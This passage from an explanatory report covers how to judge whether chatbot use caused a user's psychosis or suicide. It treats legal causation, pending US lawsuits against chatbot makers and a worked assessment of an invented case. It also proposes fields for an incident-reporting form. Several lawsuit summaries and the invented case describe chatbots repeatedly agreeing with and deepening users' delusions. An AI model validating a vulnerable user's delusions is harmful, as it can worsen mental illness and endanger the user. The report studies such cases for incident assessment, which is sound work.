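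A substantial factor must be more than remote or trivial, but it doesn't have to be the only cause. Clara's lost sleep, her grief and the chatbot could all qualify. She would have to prove that the chatbot was more likely than not a substantial factor, but not that it was responsible for more than half of her illness. Conduct generally doesn't qualify if the same harm would have happened anyway, so the course of her condition before the heavy use would still matter.

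### Causation in the chatbot suits

As of early December 2026, no US court appears to have decided at trial whether a chatbot caused a user's psychosis or suicide. Most rulings so far concern whether and where suits can proceed.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the suicide of her son, Sewell Setzer. Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother’s Lawsuit Over Suicide* (2025) reports the complaint's allegation that he died moments after telling a chatbot that he would "come home right now". The short gap alone would prove little about someone who often talked to the chatbot, but his last message suggests that he connected his death with the chatbot. Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025) reports that in May 2025 a federal judge let the wrongful death claim and several others proceed, and dismissed a claim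 for intentional infliction of emotional distress. At that stage a judge assumes the alleged facts are true, so the ruling did not test whether the chatbot caused the death. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026.

Many of the suits against OpenAI are in one coordinated proceeding in San Francisco, which began with twelve cases in February 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The California Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) lists both *Raine* and Alan Brooks's suit. By 1 December, the proceeding included 33 cases, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

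The plaintiffs make different causal claims, which need different evidence about timing:

- Zane Shamblin's family blames a change of model. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) says they allege that ChatGPT caused the 23-year-old's mental illness and suicide after its upgrade to GPT-4o. The latency should therefore run from the day he received GPT-4o.
- A man with bipolar disorder claims that ChatGPT worsened an existing illness. He alleges that it drove him deeper into delusions he had shared with it, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*. He needs evidence that his condition changed course after he began using it.
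- A North Carolina couple claim that their daughter was well before. Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot* reports their allegation that Gemini led a "once-healthy" 13-year-old into a life-threatening obsession. Google can test the word "healthy" against her school and medical records.

The family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, relies partly on the content of his conversations. His father told KQED that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions with ChatGPT. Mathias had written on the back of a painting that "the flourishing mind suffers". The match would be stronger evidence of influence if ChatGPT introduced the theme before he made the painting. If he brought the idea to ChatGPT, the match would show only that they discussed a subject he had raised, and the family would need other evidence that the replies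 made him worse.

One person's history can also raise more than one causal question. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) explains that a state suit centres on whether ChatGPT contributed to the killing, and a federal suit on whether it contributed to his suicide. In April 2026 the federal judge declined to pause the federal suit, finding "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve everything in it. The federal complaint, quoted in The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, describes a delusional world that Soelberg was "more than ready to believe". The plaintiffs' lawyers can accept that he was vulnerable and still argue that neither death would have happened without ChatGPT.

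OpenAI's defence in *Raine* relies partly on timing. The company says that Adam's suicidal thoughts began years before he used ChatGPT. *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide* (Kang, 2025) reports that it also blames his misuse of the product. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, said in a statement reported by Claims Journal that OpenAI was faulting Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". Whether Adam misused ChatGPT is a separate question from whether the conversations changed what he did.

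A company can also win without disproving causation. In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. If the judge agrees, the case could end without a finding on what ChatGPT contributed.

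If a case reaches trial, the outcome may depend on which rival causes the jurors hear about. Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials* reports that the two sides in California's litigation over social media and teenagers' mental health argued in 2026 over whether to tell jurors about alleged domestic violence in the teenagers' homes. Leaving out such evidence could make a sudden decline in mental health look unexplained, but including it could lead jurors to overlook that violence at home and a harmful product can act together.

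### A model finding

The following finding uses the dates already given for Clara and adds a few invented details.

> Heavy use of the chatbot possibly contributed to Clara's delusion that her dead father was speaking to her through it. Her chat log shows that heavy use began between 3 and 17 March 2025. The delusion began between 20 April, when her sister remembers her mentioning it, and 2 May, when she first typed it. The latency is therefore 34 to 60 days, measured from the start of heavy use because the family blames the all-night conversations and Clara had previously used the chatbot only for bookkeeping. It is 433 to 445 days if measured from first use, and −2 to 10 days if measured from the model update of 22 April. Her medical records show no earlier psychosis, but her husband remembers that she slept badly from January. Nobody recorded her sleep or state of mind at the time, so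 she may already have been falling ill in March. Lost sleep and grief are rival explanations, as her father had died in November 2024. Heavy use that began in March cannot have started her sleep problem, though it may have made it worse. A drug test at the hospital was negative. In the surviving log, Clara states the belief first and the chatbot then repeatedly agrees with it. She stopped using the chatbot on 14 June and began an antipsychotic on 16 June, and the delusion faded over six weeks. The two changes came too close together to separate their effects, and she has not gone back to the chatbot. The grade is "possible" under the WHO–UMC criteria. A deleted chat in which the chatbot suggested the idea before Clara did would strengthen the case. A message from February in which she describes signs from her father would show that the heavy use did not start the delusion, but it could still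 have made it worse.

An overstated version might read, "The April update triggered psychosis in a healthy woman within ten days." This wording uses the shortest of the three intervals and leaves out the possibility that the delusion came first. It also calls Clara healthy, although she had been sleeping badly for months.

The evidence doesn't justify a dismissive finding such as "Clara was already unwell, had used the chatbot safely for a year, and recovered on medication, so the chatbot played no part." She used it for bookkeeping that year, which is weak evidence that all-night conversations about her father were safe. Her poor sleep in January doesn't rule out later worsening, and an antipsychotic can relieve a delusion whether or not a chatbot helped to cause it.

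The assessor should give every reader the same grade. An incident database may need only the opening sentence, the latency and the grade. A regulator also needs the model version and a list of what is still unknown. If a court asks whether the chatbot was more likely than not a substantial factor, an assessor who puts the probability at 35% has to answer no. Writing that the timing is "consistent with" causation would be accurate but could mislead jurors, because the timing in Clara's case is also consistent with grief and lost sleep.

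### What an incident form should ask

The Commission's draft reporting form has five sections, including ones for administrative information and data about the system, according to OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents* (2025). Whatever its layout, a form needs the following fields to support a finding like Clara's.

| Field | What to record |
|---|---|
| Claim | The harm, and whether the chatbot allegedly started, hastened, worsened or coloured it |
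| Exposure | First use, start of heavy use, model version and memory setting |
| Onset | First sign, crisis and start of treatment, as separate dates |
| Certainty of dates | Earliest and latest possible date for each event, and the source |
| Earlier course | Symptoms, sleep, work and diagnoses before exposure, with "none" and "not known" as separate answers |
| Rival causes | Drugs, changes of medication, physical illness, bereavement and other events, with dates |
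| Stopping and resuming | Dates, who decided, what else changed, and what happened to the harm |
| Reporter | Relationship to the user, and when the reporter first suspected the chatbot |
| Records | Which chat logs and medical records exist, and who holds them |
| Assessment | Starting point, method, grade and evidence that would change it |

A completed form would contain some of the most private facts about a person's life, and removing the name may not hide who the person is. At the pooled rate used earlier, a city of 500,000 adults would have only about 11 people with a first episode of psychosis each month. A public entry that gives the city, month, age and sex could easily identify one of them.

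Replacing calendar dates with day numbers helps hide when a person fell ill. Clara's entry could call the start of heavy use day 0 and place the onset between days 34 and 60. But if the entry also gives the time between a model update and the onset, anyone who knows the update's release date can work out roughly when she fell ill. A public database could leave out that interval and let approved researchers see it under a confidentiality agreement.

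Chat logs are harder to share because they contain months of private conversation, often about relatives and friends who never agreed to its disclosure. Sending only selected passages protects privacy better but lets the sender choose the evidence. An independent assessor could read the whole log in confidence and pass on only the dates, daily message counts and relevant passages.

Consent is difficult too, because relatives often write the reports and a user who has recovered may not want their psychosis recorded in any database. Where the user is alive and able to decide, database staff should ask their permission before collecting medical records or chat logs. A long form will also deter some families from reporting. A short first form could cover only the harm, the main dates and contact details, and an assessor could request the rest if the case is serious enough to investigate.
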